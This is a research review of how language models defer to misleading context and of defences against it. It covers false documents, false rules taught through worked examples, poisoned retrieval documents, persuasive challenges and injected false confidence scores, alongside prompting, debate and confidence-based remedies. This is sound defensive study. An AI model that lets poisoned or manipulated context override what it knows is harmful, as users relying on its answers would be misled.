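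A more serious limitation is that Wan and colleagues tested the warnings only on false claims. They told the analyst to issue a warning if the evidence implied that the claim was true, which accurate evidence for a true claim also does. The warnings might therefore reduce belief in true claims just as much. In a separate check, GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated pieces of evidence as supporting their claims, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that deceptive intent is detectable. But GPT-5 would presumably recognise honest evidence as supportive just as easily. The results show that warnings make models more sceptical, but not that they help models distinguish true claims from false ones.

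### False rules with worked examples

A prompt can also mislead a model by teaching it a false rule. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built FakeContext-Bench to test this. It has 3,500 short questions based on 700 false theories in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. They adapted 200 of the theories from pseudoscience found online and modelled the rest on similar mistakes. In a typical prompt, a user presents a theory of their own, works through several examples using its rule, and then asks a question about the real world.

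In one example, the user claims that every moving object has a "motion force", which is its actual average net force. The false rule and the correct one are:

false rule: force = mass × final velocity ÷ time

correct rule: force = mass × change in velocity ÷ time

The prompt contains three worked examples, followed by a question about the actual average net force on a real 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 4 × 6 ÷ 3 = 8 newtons. The false rule gives 4 × 18 ÷ 3 = 24 newtons.

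The benchmark's main measure is the Reality Rate, which leaves out answers that match neither rule:

Reality Rate = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + answers that follow the false rule)

Among the Qwen3 base models, the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion, while accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. The larger models were much better at working out a rule from examples, but no better at recognising that the rule didn't apply.

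Li, Liu and colleagues call this an inverse trend, although the evidence for a decline is weak. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 27.7% and 27.5%, almost the same as the smallest model, so the fall comes entirely from the 14-billion-parameter model. The lack of improvement is more informative, because larger models presumably know more science, which should have raised their Reality Rate if they resisted the false rules as well as smaller models did.

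To find out what misled the models, the researchers removed parts of the prompt. Removing the worked examples raised the Reality Rate by an average of 29.8 percentage points, while removing the statement of the theory raised it by only 7.5 points, so the examples misled the models more than the theory did.

Removing both raised the Reality Rate by 43.8 points, to roughly 70%, so nearly a third of the counted answers matched the false rule even when the prompt contained nothing misleading. Some of the theories probably reflect mistakes the models make anyway, and the benchmark doesn't filter out questions that a model can't answer alone.

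The researchers also found neurons in the later layers of the 4-billion-parameter model that became more active after the worked examples and favoured the false answer. Resetting the top 50 to the activity they had without the examples moved the margin towards the correct answer by only 0.07 in log-odds, so these neurons probably explain little of the behaviour.

Following the examples can be reasonable. People usually put worked examples in a prompt to show a model which rule to use, and a base model has learned to continue patterns. But the question about force is about the actual value for a real object, so a model that answers 24 newtons has applied the rule where it doesn't hold.

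### Frontier models

Li, Liu and colleagues also tested six current models from leading developers:

| Model | Correct answer | Followed the false rule | Neither | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
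| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

Five of the six systems did considerably better than the Qwen3 base models, but only GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct answer more often than the answer implied by the false rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse than a base model with 0.6 billion parameters. These systems differ from the Qwen3 base models in training as well as size, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

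*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) found that poisoned documents succeeded about 12 to 30 percentage points less often against a group of frontier models than against a group of cheaper ones, depending on the kind of document. However, resistance did not improve steadily from one model version to the next.

Studies of persuasion in conversation also find that stronger models generally resist better, but not consistently. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models with three rounds of misleading arguments. Weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B were easier to persuade, but even GPT-4o, the best of the nine, kept its correct position only 27% of the time on MMLU-Pro. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), the smallest of six models, Llama-3.2-3B, made 82.5% of its changes of belief immediately after the first persuasive message. Susceptibility was uneven across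 the other sizes, and GPT-4o-mini resisted best overall.

### Why the findings on size differ

The studies that find an advantage for larger models and those that don't differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Misleading text | What it scores | Models used to compare sizes | Known facts only? | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouilhé and colleagues | One false sentence | Whether the answer comes from memory or the text | Base and tuned | No | Usually helps |
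| De Marez and colleagues | A person's endorsement | Which of two answers is more probable | Base and tuned | Yes | Helps tuned models, no clear trend in base models |
| Yigit-Sert | Three false explanations | Correct answers lost | Two tuned models | Yes | No clear difference |
| Wan and colleagues | Three pieces of revised evidence | Belief in a claim, from 1 to 5 | Two tuned models | No | Higher final belief, smaller rise |
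| Li, Liu and colleagues | A false rule with worked examples | Correct answer or false rule's answer | Base | No | No gain, then a small loss |

The best-supported explanation for the differing results on model size is the kind of misleading text used. Kukreja and colleagues found that size had opposite effects for false statements and random words within the same model families. In a second comparison, the largest Qwen3 base model was much better than the smallest at resisting a bare false sentence, but not at resisting a fluent passage, and larger models had no advantage against worked examples. Since all of these were base models, a lack of instruction tuning can't explain why the results differ.

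Researchers are less certain which feature of a persuasive passage removes the advantage of larger models. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, 128 tokens of this irrelevant text raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In the two smallest Pythia models, false answers became less common as the paragraph grew longer. Extra text can therefore remove the advantage of larger Pythia models even if it contains no argument. The paragraph often reduced false answers in the other two families, by up to 28 points in Qwen3 and 39 points in Ministral-3, so the content of a passage probably matters more in those families.

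The choice of score also matters, since the larger Qwen2.5 model looks worse on final belief but better on the rise in belief. Jeripity Venkata points out that the correct answer can also depend on the instructions, because a prompt may ask the model to answer from the document or from its own knowledge.

*Task Matters* (2025) kept the underlying knowledge the same and varied the task. Conflicts between text and memory substantially harmed performance on tasks that required a lot of knowledge, but had little effect on tasks that required little. The task therefore affects deference, but it is still conjecture that differences in task explain the disagreement about model size, because none of these studies gave persuasive evidence to models of several sizes under both kinds of instruction.

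De Marez and colleagues showed that instruction tuning changes the effect of model size when the misleading text is a short endorsement. It is unknown whether tuning also does this when the text is persuasive evidence. Li, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of size only in base models, and tuned models of the same sizes might have shown an improvement.

The effect of testing only known facts is also uncertain. Including unknown facts should favour larger models, which know more. But filtering the questions separately for each model can create the opposite bias, because larger models are then tested on more of the difficult questions. A fair comparison needs questions that all the compared models can answer.

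### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations together by using questions like the one about force, because the same false rule can appear in several forms. They would need a few model families with base and tuned versions at several sizes. They would first ask every model each question several times without misleading text. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) does this with five independent answers per question and keeps only the questions that a model answers accurately enough. To compare model sizes, the researchers would then keep only the questions that all the models passed.

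The researchers would present each remaining question with the false rule in four forms: a bare statement, the statement followed by irrelevant text, a passage that argues for the rule, and a set of worked examples. The last three would be equally long. Half of the prompts would ask what answer follows from the text, and the other half would ask what is true. The researchers would measure the truth margin before and after adding the text to separate the model's initial certainty from the effect of the added text.

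The explanations predict different results:

- If arguments and examples remove the advantage of size, larger models should keep it against the bare statement and the irrelevant text but lose it against the other two forms, even when the prompt asks what is true.
- If length is responsible, the irrelevant text should remove the advantage as well.
- If the instruction is responsible, larger models should lose their advantage only when the prompt asks what follows from the text.
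- If the difference comes from instruction tuning, it should appear in the base models and not in the tuned ones.
- If unknown facts are responsible, the advantage should return once the comparison includes only questions that all the models can answer.

More than one of these could be true. The experiment should also present correct rules, in the same four forms, on questions the models get wrong. This would show whether larger models are better at telling correct rules from false ones or just more likely to follow any rule.

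## Prompts that ask a model to check a document first

The easiest way to reduce undue deference is a better prompt, because it requires no retraining and can be used with any model. Confidence-aware prompting asks a model to assess its own answer and the document's reliability before deciding which to rely on, a comparison the model doesn't make when it answers directly.

### Four steps before the answer

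The model answers from memory, finds the document's answer, assesses each, and then chooses. For the false sentence about Poland, the prompt could read:

> Question: What is the capital of Poland?
>
> Document: The capital of Poland is London.
>
> 1. Answer the question from your own knowledge, ignoring the document.
> 2. Write down the document's answer.
> 3. List the facts that support your own answer and rate how sure you are of it. Then rate how reliable the document seems, given those facts.
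> 4. Choose the answer more likely to be true, and put it alone on the last line.

A model that follows these steps should write Warsaw, then London, recall that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, and keep Warsaw. If the document reports that Spain won the 2026 World Cup final, the same steps should lead the model to replace Argentina with Spain, because nothing it learned in training rules out a newer champion.

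The first step is less reliable when the document is already in the prompt, since the false sentence can influence what the model recalls. A developer can avoid this by asking the question once without the document and once with it, then giving the model both answers to compare. This takes three calls to the model instead of one.

### Self-guided prompts and fixed rules

The procedure comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?* They wanted models to answer correctly whether the document was right or wrong, a goal they call situated faithfulness, and they scored it as an average:

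situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true documents + accuracy with false documents) ÷ 2

GPT-4o mini answered 59.0% of the questions correctly without documents. If a false document can't help a model answer a question it would otherwise get wrong, GPT-4o mini's highest possible score is (100 + 59.0) ÷ 2, or 79.5%.

Huang and colleagues tested two self-guided prompts, in which the model makes the final choice. The implicit prompt puts the question before the document, warns that the document may not be trustworthy, and asks for only the answer. The explicit prompt follows the steps above, with separate calls for the two initial answers. It also includes three worked examples of the reasoning, two using a false document and one using a true document.

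In the rule-based alternative, the model supplies a signal and a fixed rule makes the choice. Huang and colleagues tried five rules:

- Keep the model's own answer if the model judges it correct when asked.
- Keep the model's own answer if its probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.
- Follow the document if the model judges it correct when asked.
- Follow the document if the probability of the answer based on it exceeds a threshold.
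- Choose whichever of the two answers has the higher probability.

The questions came from six collections: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA, ClashEval, FreshQA and RedditQA. FreshQA includes facts that change over time, and Huang and colleagues built RedditQA from Reddit posts that contained factual mistakes. Every question appeared once with a true document and once with a false one. For most of the collections other than RedditQA, GPT-4o wrote the false documents by altering true ones.

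The table gives average accuracy over the six collections, calculated from the published results. The rule shown is the second in the list, which did best overall.

| Method | GPT-4o mini: true documents | False documents | Average | Llama-3-8B: true documents | False documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 93.3% | 10.1% | 51.7% | 91.8% | 10.2% | 51.0% |
| Implicit prompt | 91.6% | 46.2% | 68.9% | 86.4% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
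| Explicit prompt | 87.1% | 51.9% | 69.5% | 79.5% | 27.5% | 53.5% |
| Best rule | 81.4% | 52.5% | 66.9% | 74.1% | 43.3% | 58.7% |

Self-guided prompts suited the stronger models. They raised GPT-4o mini's average by up to 17.8 points and GPT-4o's by up to 24.2, from 53.9% to 78.1%. The best rule reached 74.3% on GPT-4o. On Llama-3-8B, the rule did better than either prompt, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to Llama's weaker reasoning. When they asked which city Richard Daley had governed for 21 years, Llama's response gave his dates as mayor of Chicago. It then stated that it had no information about his time in any other city, and accepted a document that named Philadelphia.

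Another method was to prompt the model to delete any sentences it judged false and then answer from the rest. This scored below the ordinary prompt on two of the three models and only slightly above it on the third, GPT-4o.

These averages treat true and false documents as equally common, which few search systems would resemble. If a method loses *a* points of accuracy with true documents and gains *b* points with false ones, it pays off only when the share of false documents exceeds

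a ÷ (a + b)

For GPT-4o mini, this break-even share of false documents is about 4.5% for the implicit prompt, 13% for the explicit prompt and 22% for the rule. For Llama, it is about 27% even for the implicit prompt. A company that searches its own well-kept files could therefore lose accuracy by adding any of these checks.

### Mixed results on later models

In June 2026, Sun, Shang and colleagues applied these methods to six models in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. The models judged whether a claim was true after reading evidence that was either correct or altered by GPT-4o. Each cell gives accuracy with altered evidence, then with correct evidence. The rule in the last column is to follow the evidence if the model judges that evidence correct.

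| Model | Implicit prompt | Explicit prompt | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.5%, 59.9% | 54.1%, 64.4% | 55.2%, 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9%, 21.9% | 57.5%, 66.9% | 55.6%, 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.8%, 60.1% | 19.3%, 23.6% | 58.5%, 64.3% |
| Phi-4 | 50.1%, 60.8% | 41.8%, 50.8% | 52.5%, 66.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.4%, 60.0% | 32.6%, 38.6% | 54.9%, 61.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6%, 38.8% | 10.3%, 18.8% | 27.6%, 10.3% |

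The earlier advice about strong and weak models doesn't generalize well. Explicit reasoning was the best of the three methods for Gemini but by far the worst for Qwen3-32B, even though Qwen3-32B is not a weak model. The rule beat the explicit prompt on five of the six models, including GPT-4o mini, for which Huang and colleagues had found the opposite.

Some of these differences may have little to do with deference. The task has two possible verdicts, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 20% with correct evidence probably gave many answers that the scoring could not use, rather than contradicting the evidence four times out of five. The prompt may have led it to write in an unexpected format.

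The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary prompt, so it can't show how much any of the methods helped. Developers would have to test the methods on the model they plan to use, as Huang and colleagues recommend for anyone with suitable test questions. Neither study covers the frontier models of late 2026.

### Telling a model which source to use

A blunter prompt tells the model which source to rely on. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. With no instruction about sources, the model kept 45.3% of its correct answers when a user or document asserted a wrong one. Telling it to use only its own knowledge raised this resistance rate to 56.5%, and telling it to use only the user's statement lowered the rate to 33.2%.

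When the first instruction told the model to ignore users and documents completely, the model still lost more than two fifths of its correct answers. The instruction may have come too late. Li and colleagues had the model write its reasoning with the false claim in view and no instruction about sources. They added the instruction only when they asked for the final letter, and by then the reasoning might already have favoured the false claim. An instruction given at the start might have had a larger effect, as Jeripity Venkata's similar one did in three commercial models.

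Li and colleagues also report that the model remained just as likely to accept correct claims, though they show the correction rate only in a chart. This result is surprising, because a model that followed the instruction would ignore true claims as well as false ones. If the correction rate did not fall, the model was still using claims it had been told to ignore.

The correction rate is also based on few questions. Without any claims, the model answered 84% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 95% of the mathematics problems correctly, which left only about 195 and 66 wrong answers to correct. Li and colleagues also report that overall accuracy rose slightly, but with so few wrong answers, the model could have rejected many corrections without much effect on that figure. The result is promising, but it is weak evidence that an instruction to ignore documents has no downside.

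### A debate about the passage

Zhou and colleagues' method, Self-Reflective Debate for Contextual Reliability (SR-DCR), divides the checking among three copies of a model. A defender reads the question and the passage and argues for the passage's answer. A critic sees the question but not the passage, and argues that the passage is misleading. A judge reads the arguments and decides whether the passage is reasonable. With the sentence about Poland, the defender would argue for London and the critic for Warsaw.

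The debate runs for six rounds, counting the opening statements, and the judge's final verdict is combined with the model's confidence in the answer it gave without the passage:

| Judge's verdict on the passage | Model's confidence in its own answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Any | The answer based on the passage |
| Unreasonable | At least 0.90 | The model's own answer |
| Unreasonable | Below 0.90 | None |

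Confidence is the average probability of the words in the model's answer. Claude models don't provide these probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues asked them each question 16 more times and used the share of answers that matched the first. Confidence is used only if the judge rejects the passage, so a model with very high confidence in Warsaw will still answer London if the judge sides with the defender.

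The test used 300 questions from ClashEval with correct passages and 300 with altered ones. The ordinary prompt included four worked examples.

| Model | Ordinary prompt: correct passages | Altered passages | SR-DCR: correct passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3% | 9.0% | 95.7% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 42.3% | 94.7% | 54.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7% | 16.3% | 95.3% | 49.9% |
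| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7% | 43.0% | 91.0% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7% | 9.7% | 95.0% | 28.4% |

The debate helped four of the five models with altered passages much more than it hurt them with correct ones, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost more than it gained. The debate has a net benefit for GPT-4o only when more than about 28% of passages are false, and for Haiku only when more than about 11% are.

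The scores for altered passages may be slightly too high. Each level of alteration had 60 questions, but several of the published percentages fit only smaller totals, such as 28 correct answers out of 59. The scoring may have left out questions on which the method abstained. Counting the missing questions as wrong would lower GPT-4o's score from 54.5% to about 53%.

It is harder to tell whether the debate itself caused the improvement. Zhou and colleagues did not compare SR-DCR with a method that used only the confidence score, so the score might account for much of the gain. They also tested a simpler debate without the score, in which one copy of the model defended the passage's answer, another defended the model's own answer, and a judge chose the winner. More rounds of debate made the judge trust passages more, whether or not they were correct. Between one round and five, GPT-4o's accuracy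 rose from 70.0% to 96.0% with correct passages but fell from 57.3% to 45.3% with altered ones.

The method requires much more computation than an ordinary prompt, though Zhou and colleagues describe the extra computation as minimal because a debate already requires most of it. If the judge gives a verdict after every round, each question takes about 20 calls to the model. A full run of 600 questions with a Llama model took around seven hours on three H100 processors, or about 42 seconds per question.

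### One sentence of warning

A bare warning that the document may be wrong requires no extra calls. The implicit prompt from Huang and colleagues is close to this, but it also places the question before the document. They tested the effect of that order on GPT-4o mini with false documents. The scores with the question first almost exactly match those of the implicit prompt, so the test probably used the same warning in both orders. If so, the effects of the warning and the order can be separated:

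| Accuracy with false documents | Ordinary prompt | Warning, document first | Warning, question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12.3% | 33.3% | 48.0% |
| PopQA | 11.0% | 33.1% | 48.3% |
| RedditQA | 12.5% | 46.0% | 78.8% |

The warning alone added 21 to 34 points, and moving the question added another 15 to 33. Written reasoning added little more, since GPT-4o mini averaged only 0.6 points higher with the explicit prompt than with the implicit one.

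*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a one-sentence warning in groups of three models that discussed a question and then chose an answer by vote or consensus. When all three models had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points with voting and 28 with consensus. Adding another model to list unsupported claims before the vote did not help.

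When the passage was true or there was no passage, the warning changed accuracy by −6 to +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The paper therefore recommends the warning even when the passage's reliability is unknown. That is probably good advice for groups like these, although the test was too imprecise to rule out a loss of several points.

Han and colleagues measured the effect of a misinformation warning as a percentage change in how often models adopted false answers:

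change = (rate with the warning − rate without it) ÷ rate without it

All the paragraphs in this test argued for wrong answers, so a warning that made a model ignore every document would get the best possible score, −100%.

### Better judgement or more stubbornness

A prompt may raise resistance only by making a model more stubborn, as the Reflection prompt and the anti-sycophancy prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested seem to have done. To rule this out, a study also has to report the correction rate.

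Few of the studies do so directly. Li and colleagues calculate a correction rate but give no figure for it under their instructions. Huang, Sun and Zhou and their colleagues report accuracy with true documents, which includes questions the models could answer anyway and so understates any loss of corrections. For the results of Huang and colleagues, however, the accuracy without documents makes it possible to set limits on both rates:

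resistance rate ≤ accuracy with false documents ÷ accuracy without documents

correction rate ≥ (accuracy with true documents − accuracy without documents) ÷ (100% − accuracy without documents)

The first is an upper limit because a model may get a few answers right after a false document that it got wrong without one. The second is a lower limit because it assumes that true documents never cost the model a correct answer. The real rates are probably close to these limits:

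| Method | GPT-4o mini: resistance | Correction | Llama-3-8B: resistance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 17% | 84% | 22% | 84% |
| Implicit prompt | 78% | 80% | 53% | 74% |
| Explicit prompt | 88% | 68% | 58% | 61% |
| Best rule | 89% | 54% | 91% | 51% |

The implicit prompt raised GPT-4o mini's resistance by about 61 points and lowered correction by only 4, so it did not simply make the model stubborn. Switching from the implicit to the explicit prompt added 10 points of resistance but lost 12 of correction, which looks more like a shift towards stubbornness. On Llama, the explicit prompt added 5 points of resistance and lost 13 of correction.

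For GPT-4o mini, the two rates total about 158% with the implicit prompt, far above the 100% of an undiscerning model. But the rule in the last row reaches about 143% without assessing the document, which it uses only when the model's own answer has a low probability. On this rough measure, reading the document critically added about 15 points. For Llama, the implicit prompt totals about 127% and the rule about 142%, so asking the model to judge the document worked less well than relying on its confidence in its own answer.

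## How well confidence identifies a bad document

Every remedy that uses a model's confidence assumes that the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A remedy that measures confidence after the model reads the document also assumes that a false document doesn't distort the measurement. Some of the rules Huang and colleagues tested need only the first assumption, while a rule that picks the more probable of two answers needs both.

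### Three ways to measure confidence

Token probability is the probability a model gives to the words of its answer, usually averaged over the words so that length alone doesn't lower the score. Stated confidence is the model's reply when asked how sure it is or whether its answer is true. Agreement is the share of answers that match when the model answers the same question several times.

| Signal | What it requires | When the measurement happens |
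|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Access to the model's probabilities | While the model writes its answer |
| Stated confidence | Another question to the model | After the answer |
| Agreement | Several answers to the same question | After the last of them |

A developer can take any of these measurements with or without the document in the prompt. Measurements taken without it estimate how well the model learned the fact in training, which is the confidence used in the earlier Bayes' rule example. If the document is included, they instead estimate the model's confidence in an answer given that text. This confidence can be nearly total when the model copies "London" from a passage, even if the model has no good evidence that the passage is true.

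In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) compared several signals on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They scored each signal by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last row of the table is for a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

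| Signal | AUC on TriviaQA | AUC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.77–0.81 | 0.55–0.60 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63–0.74 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Probe | 0.77–0.82 | 0.73–0.76 |

Token probability is a fairly useful guide to correctness on ordinary trivia, but close to useless on TruthfulQA's misconceptions. A popular misconception probably appears many times in a model's training data, so the model can give it as high a probability as a fact. The probe did better, which suggests that a model's internal activity contains information about correctness that is missing from its probabilities. However, a probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and the figures are for the best of several versions.

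### ClashEval's correction

In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a document's answer less often when they were surer of their own. They turned this into a rule that asks each question twice and compares the average token probabilities of the two answers:

- If the answer without the document has the higher probability, use that answer.
- Otherwise, use the answer given with the document.

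The comparison favors the document's answer, because probabilities are usually close to 1 when the model can read the answer in the document, but spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 when it can't. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried ranking each probability among others obtained the same way, with or without the document, and using the answer with the higher percentile.

In half the test cases only the model's own answer was right, and in the other half only the document was. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

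| Model | Correction | Accuracy | Adopted a false value | Kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 61.5% | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Probabilities | 69.3% | 39% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | Percentiles | 75.4% | 21% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 53.9% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Percentiles | 70.1% | 22% | 29% |
| Llama-3 | None | 50.0% | 53% | 4% |
| Llama-3 | Percentiles | 64.9% | 22% | 38% |

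Using memory more often doesn't fully explain the gains. When Wu and colleagues randomly replaced GPT-4o's answers with its original ones from memory, until it rejected as many correct documents as the percentile version did, accuracy was only 57.5%. But the correction also made all three models reject correct documents more often. For GPT-4o, the percentile version improves accuracy only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of the cases where it disagrees with the model's original answer.

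The rule fails when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model learned that Argentina are football's world champions and gives that answer a probability of 0.95. After reading a report that Spain won the 2026 final, it gives "Spain" a probability of 0.90. The rule keeps Argentina because its probability is higher. Converting the probabilities to percentiles makes the mistake worse, since 0.95 is near the top of the range for answers from memory, while 0.90 may be near the bottom of the range for answers from documents.

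The same adjustment helps with the false sentence about Poland. If the model gives Warsaw 0.95 from memory and London 0.98 after reading the sentence, the simple rule chooses London. The percentile version will probably keep Warsaw, because 0.98 is typical for an answer the model has just read. In both examples the model is sure of its memory and the document contradicts it, so no threshold on these probabilities can reliably separate the two examples.

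The correction did badly when Pham Van and Tran (2026) tested it in *Don't Pick a Winner*. They used Llama-3.1-8B on nearly 11,000 pairs of ClashEval questions and documents, 89% of them with altered documents. Their score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The correction scored −55.9, compared with −40.2 for an ordinary prompt that let the model decline. This is probably partly because Llama and the document were both wrong on many of the questions. The correction has to choose one of their two answers, so it can't be right in such cases, which Wu and colleagues had left out.

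### False passages that leave no trace of doubt

Zhou, Medina and Chawla also measured how misleading text affects a model's certainty. They took questions that come with accurate passages and had GPT-4.1 mini write misleading versions of the passages. Each model answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the accurate one and 15 times with the misleading one. The researchers then looked at the questions that a model usually got right without a passage but usually got wrong with the misleading one.

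The uncertainty scores of all three models clustered more tightly, and those of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B also fell. A model that detected the contradiction should have become less certain. A fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, stayed about as certain as before. The results are given as distributions without effect sizes, so they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

The measure of uncertainty has a weakness too. It uses the raw scores that a model gives its K most likely tokens before turning them into probabilities:

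uncertainty = K ÷ sum of (score + 1) over those tokens

This uncertainty measure falls whenever the scores rise, even if they rise equally for rival answers. If the scores for Warsaw and London both rose from 20 to 30, uncertainty would fall from 0.048 to 0.032, even though the two answers would still be tied.

The prompt also told the models to answer only from the sources provided. A model that gave the passage's answer with great certainty was following that instruction, and it may have been certain about what the passage said rather than about what was true. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models come to believe false passages more firmly than their own knowledge, but better evidence that certainty measured after reading does not indicate that a passage is false. Yigit-Sert's finding that models worded their errors more assertively after false passages also supports the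 second conclusion.

### Showing a model false confidence scores

Some remedies write a confidence score into the prompt, which gives the model one more claim to defer to. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that score is false. They compared eight retrieval methods, most of them running on Llama-3.1-8B, on the URAG set of multiple-choice questions, which covers health, science, code, mathematics and general topics.

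The measure of uncertainty was the number of plausible options, meaning those with a probability above a threshold. The threshold was chosen on a separate set of questions so that the options above it included the right one about 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 would leave two plausible options.

The researchers first recorded the model's probability for each option, then asked the question again with these probabilities in the prompt. Accuracy hardly changed, except in one method that repeatedly revises its reasoning. Next they swapped the highest probability with a lower one, without changing the question, options or documents. Accuracy fell and uncertainty rose in most methods. REPLUG, which has the model read each document separately and then combines the resulting probabilities, was almost unaffected.

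Nguyen and colleagues compare the false scores to a prompt injection. A rule that applies the score outside the model avoids this danger because the score is never part of the model's input. The models became less certain as they became less accurate. The same happened on two of three question sets when the researchers mixed ten irrelevant documents with the ten retrieved ones. A model's confidence may therefore be a clearer sign of irrelevant text than of a fluent false passage, although the two studies measured uncertainty differently.

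### Reasoning models under challenge

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which might make their confidence more informative. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine reasoning models eight times after each correct answer, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The challenges were user messages, not documents, so the study bears only indirectly on retrieval.

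Writing the model's confidence beside each of its earlier answers in the conversation had made ordinary chat models steadier in previous work, but it did not help the reasoning models. Their confidence scores averaged 93.5% and clustered between 93% and 95%. The scores had an AUC of 0.57, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 57% of the time.

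The clustering may be partly an effect of the formula. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of five tokens: "The", "correct", "answer", the colon and the letter of the chosen option. If a model is certain of the first four and gives the letter a probability of 70%, its score is 0.70^(1/5), or 93%. This raises the scores toward 100% but doesn't change their order, so it can't explain the low AUC.

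Confidence was also a weak predictor of which answers would flip when challenged. The flip rate was 9.3% in the least confident third of correct answers and 6.2% in the most confident third, a difference of about six answers out of 193.

Scores measured from GPT-5.1's answers had no visible benefit in a test by Li, Krishnan and Padman. The model's accuracy over the eight challenges was 98.3% with those scores, 98.9% with random numbers and 98.5% with no scores. They report that random scores worked better than real ones, but the differences are tiny and accuracy had almost no room to rise.

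They suggest that a long justification makes a model confident whether or not the justification is sound. If so, the problem resembles the one with documents, because the probability of the final answer measures how well it follows from the text before it. Agreement across repeated answers might be more informative, because a model's reasoning can lead to different conclusions on separate attempts, but they did not test this.

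### Three signals in a trained prompt

Ye, Chen and colleagues proposed replacing the single confidence score with three signals in *Seeing through the Conflict* (January 2026). Their method, Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR), estimates whether a passage is on the topic of the question, whether its facts are consistent, and whether the model could answer on its own.

The first two signals come from two networks that turn text into lists of numbers. For a statement such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the topic network learns to give similar numbers to a paraphrase and to a contradiction, but not to an unrelated sentence. The fact network learns to give similar numbers only to the paraphrase. A passage that matches on topic but not on facts therefore looks like a conflict. A small additional network turns the three signals into an extra input, which is placed before the prompt with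 20 trained "soft tokens" (lists of numbers used in place of words). The language model's own weights don't change, and it runs at 94% of its original speed.

TCR scored 84.3 on the researchers' own test of conflict detection, compared with 71.2 for an ordinary prompt. The scores are F1, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. On TriviaQA questions, TCR also raised the share of knowledge gaps that Llama-3-8B filled using the context, from 42.4% to 69.2%.

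The results for misleading contexts in the abstract don't match those in the main results table. The abstract reports that TCR reduced harmful overrides by 29.3 percentage points, but the table gives an override rate of 61.9% for TCR and 19.5% for the ordinary prompt, in a column marked "lower is better". The table highlights the highest values as the best, so the column probably shows how often the model resisted the misleading context, and was marked "lower is better" by mistake. Even then, none of the six comparisons in the table gives a difference of 29.3 points.

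The third signal strongly predicted whether the model would change its answer. The model replaced its own answer with the document's about 42% of the time when the signal was below 0.3, but only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting the model's memory when the signal is above 0.7. But these rates combine true and false documents, so the rule might also prevent true documents from correcting a model's confident mistakes, such as the one about Argentina.

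It is also unclear how the fact network can recognise a false passage. In the published formulas, it compares the passage with the question, but a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?" makes no claim that a passage naming London could contradict. The remaining detection errors lie close to the cut-off for factual consistency. According to the researchers' analysis, missed conflicts matter most when the detector raises few false alarms. If 30% of passages are bad and the detector misses a fifth of them, those misses alone can increase the error rate by as much as six percentage points.

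### Disagreement without direction

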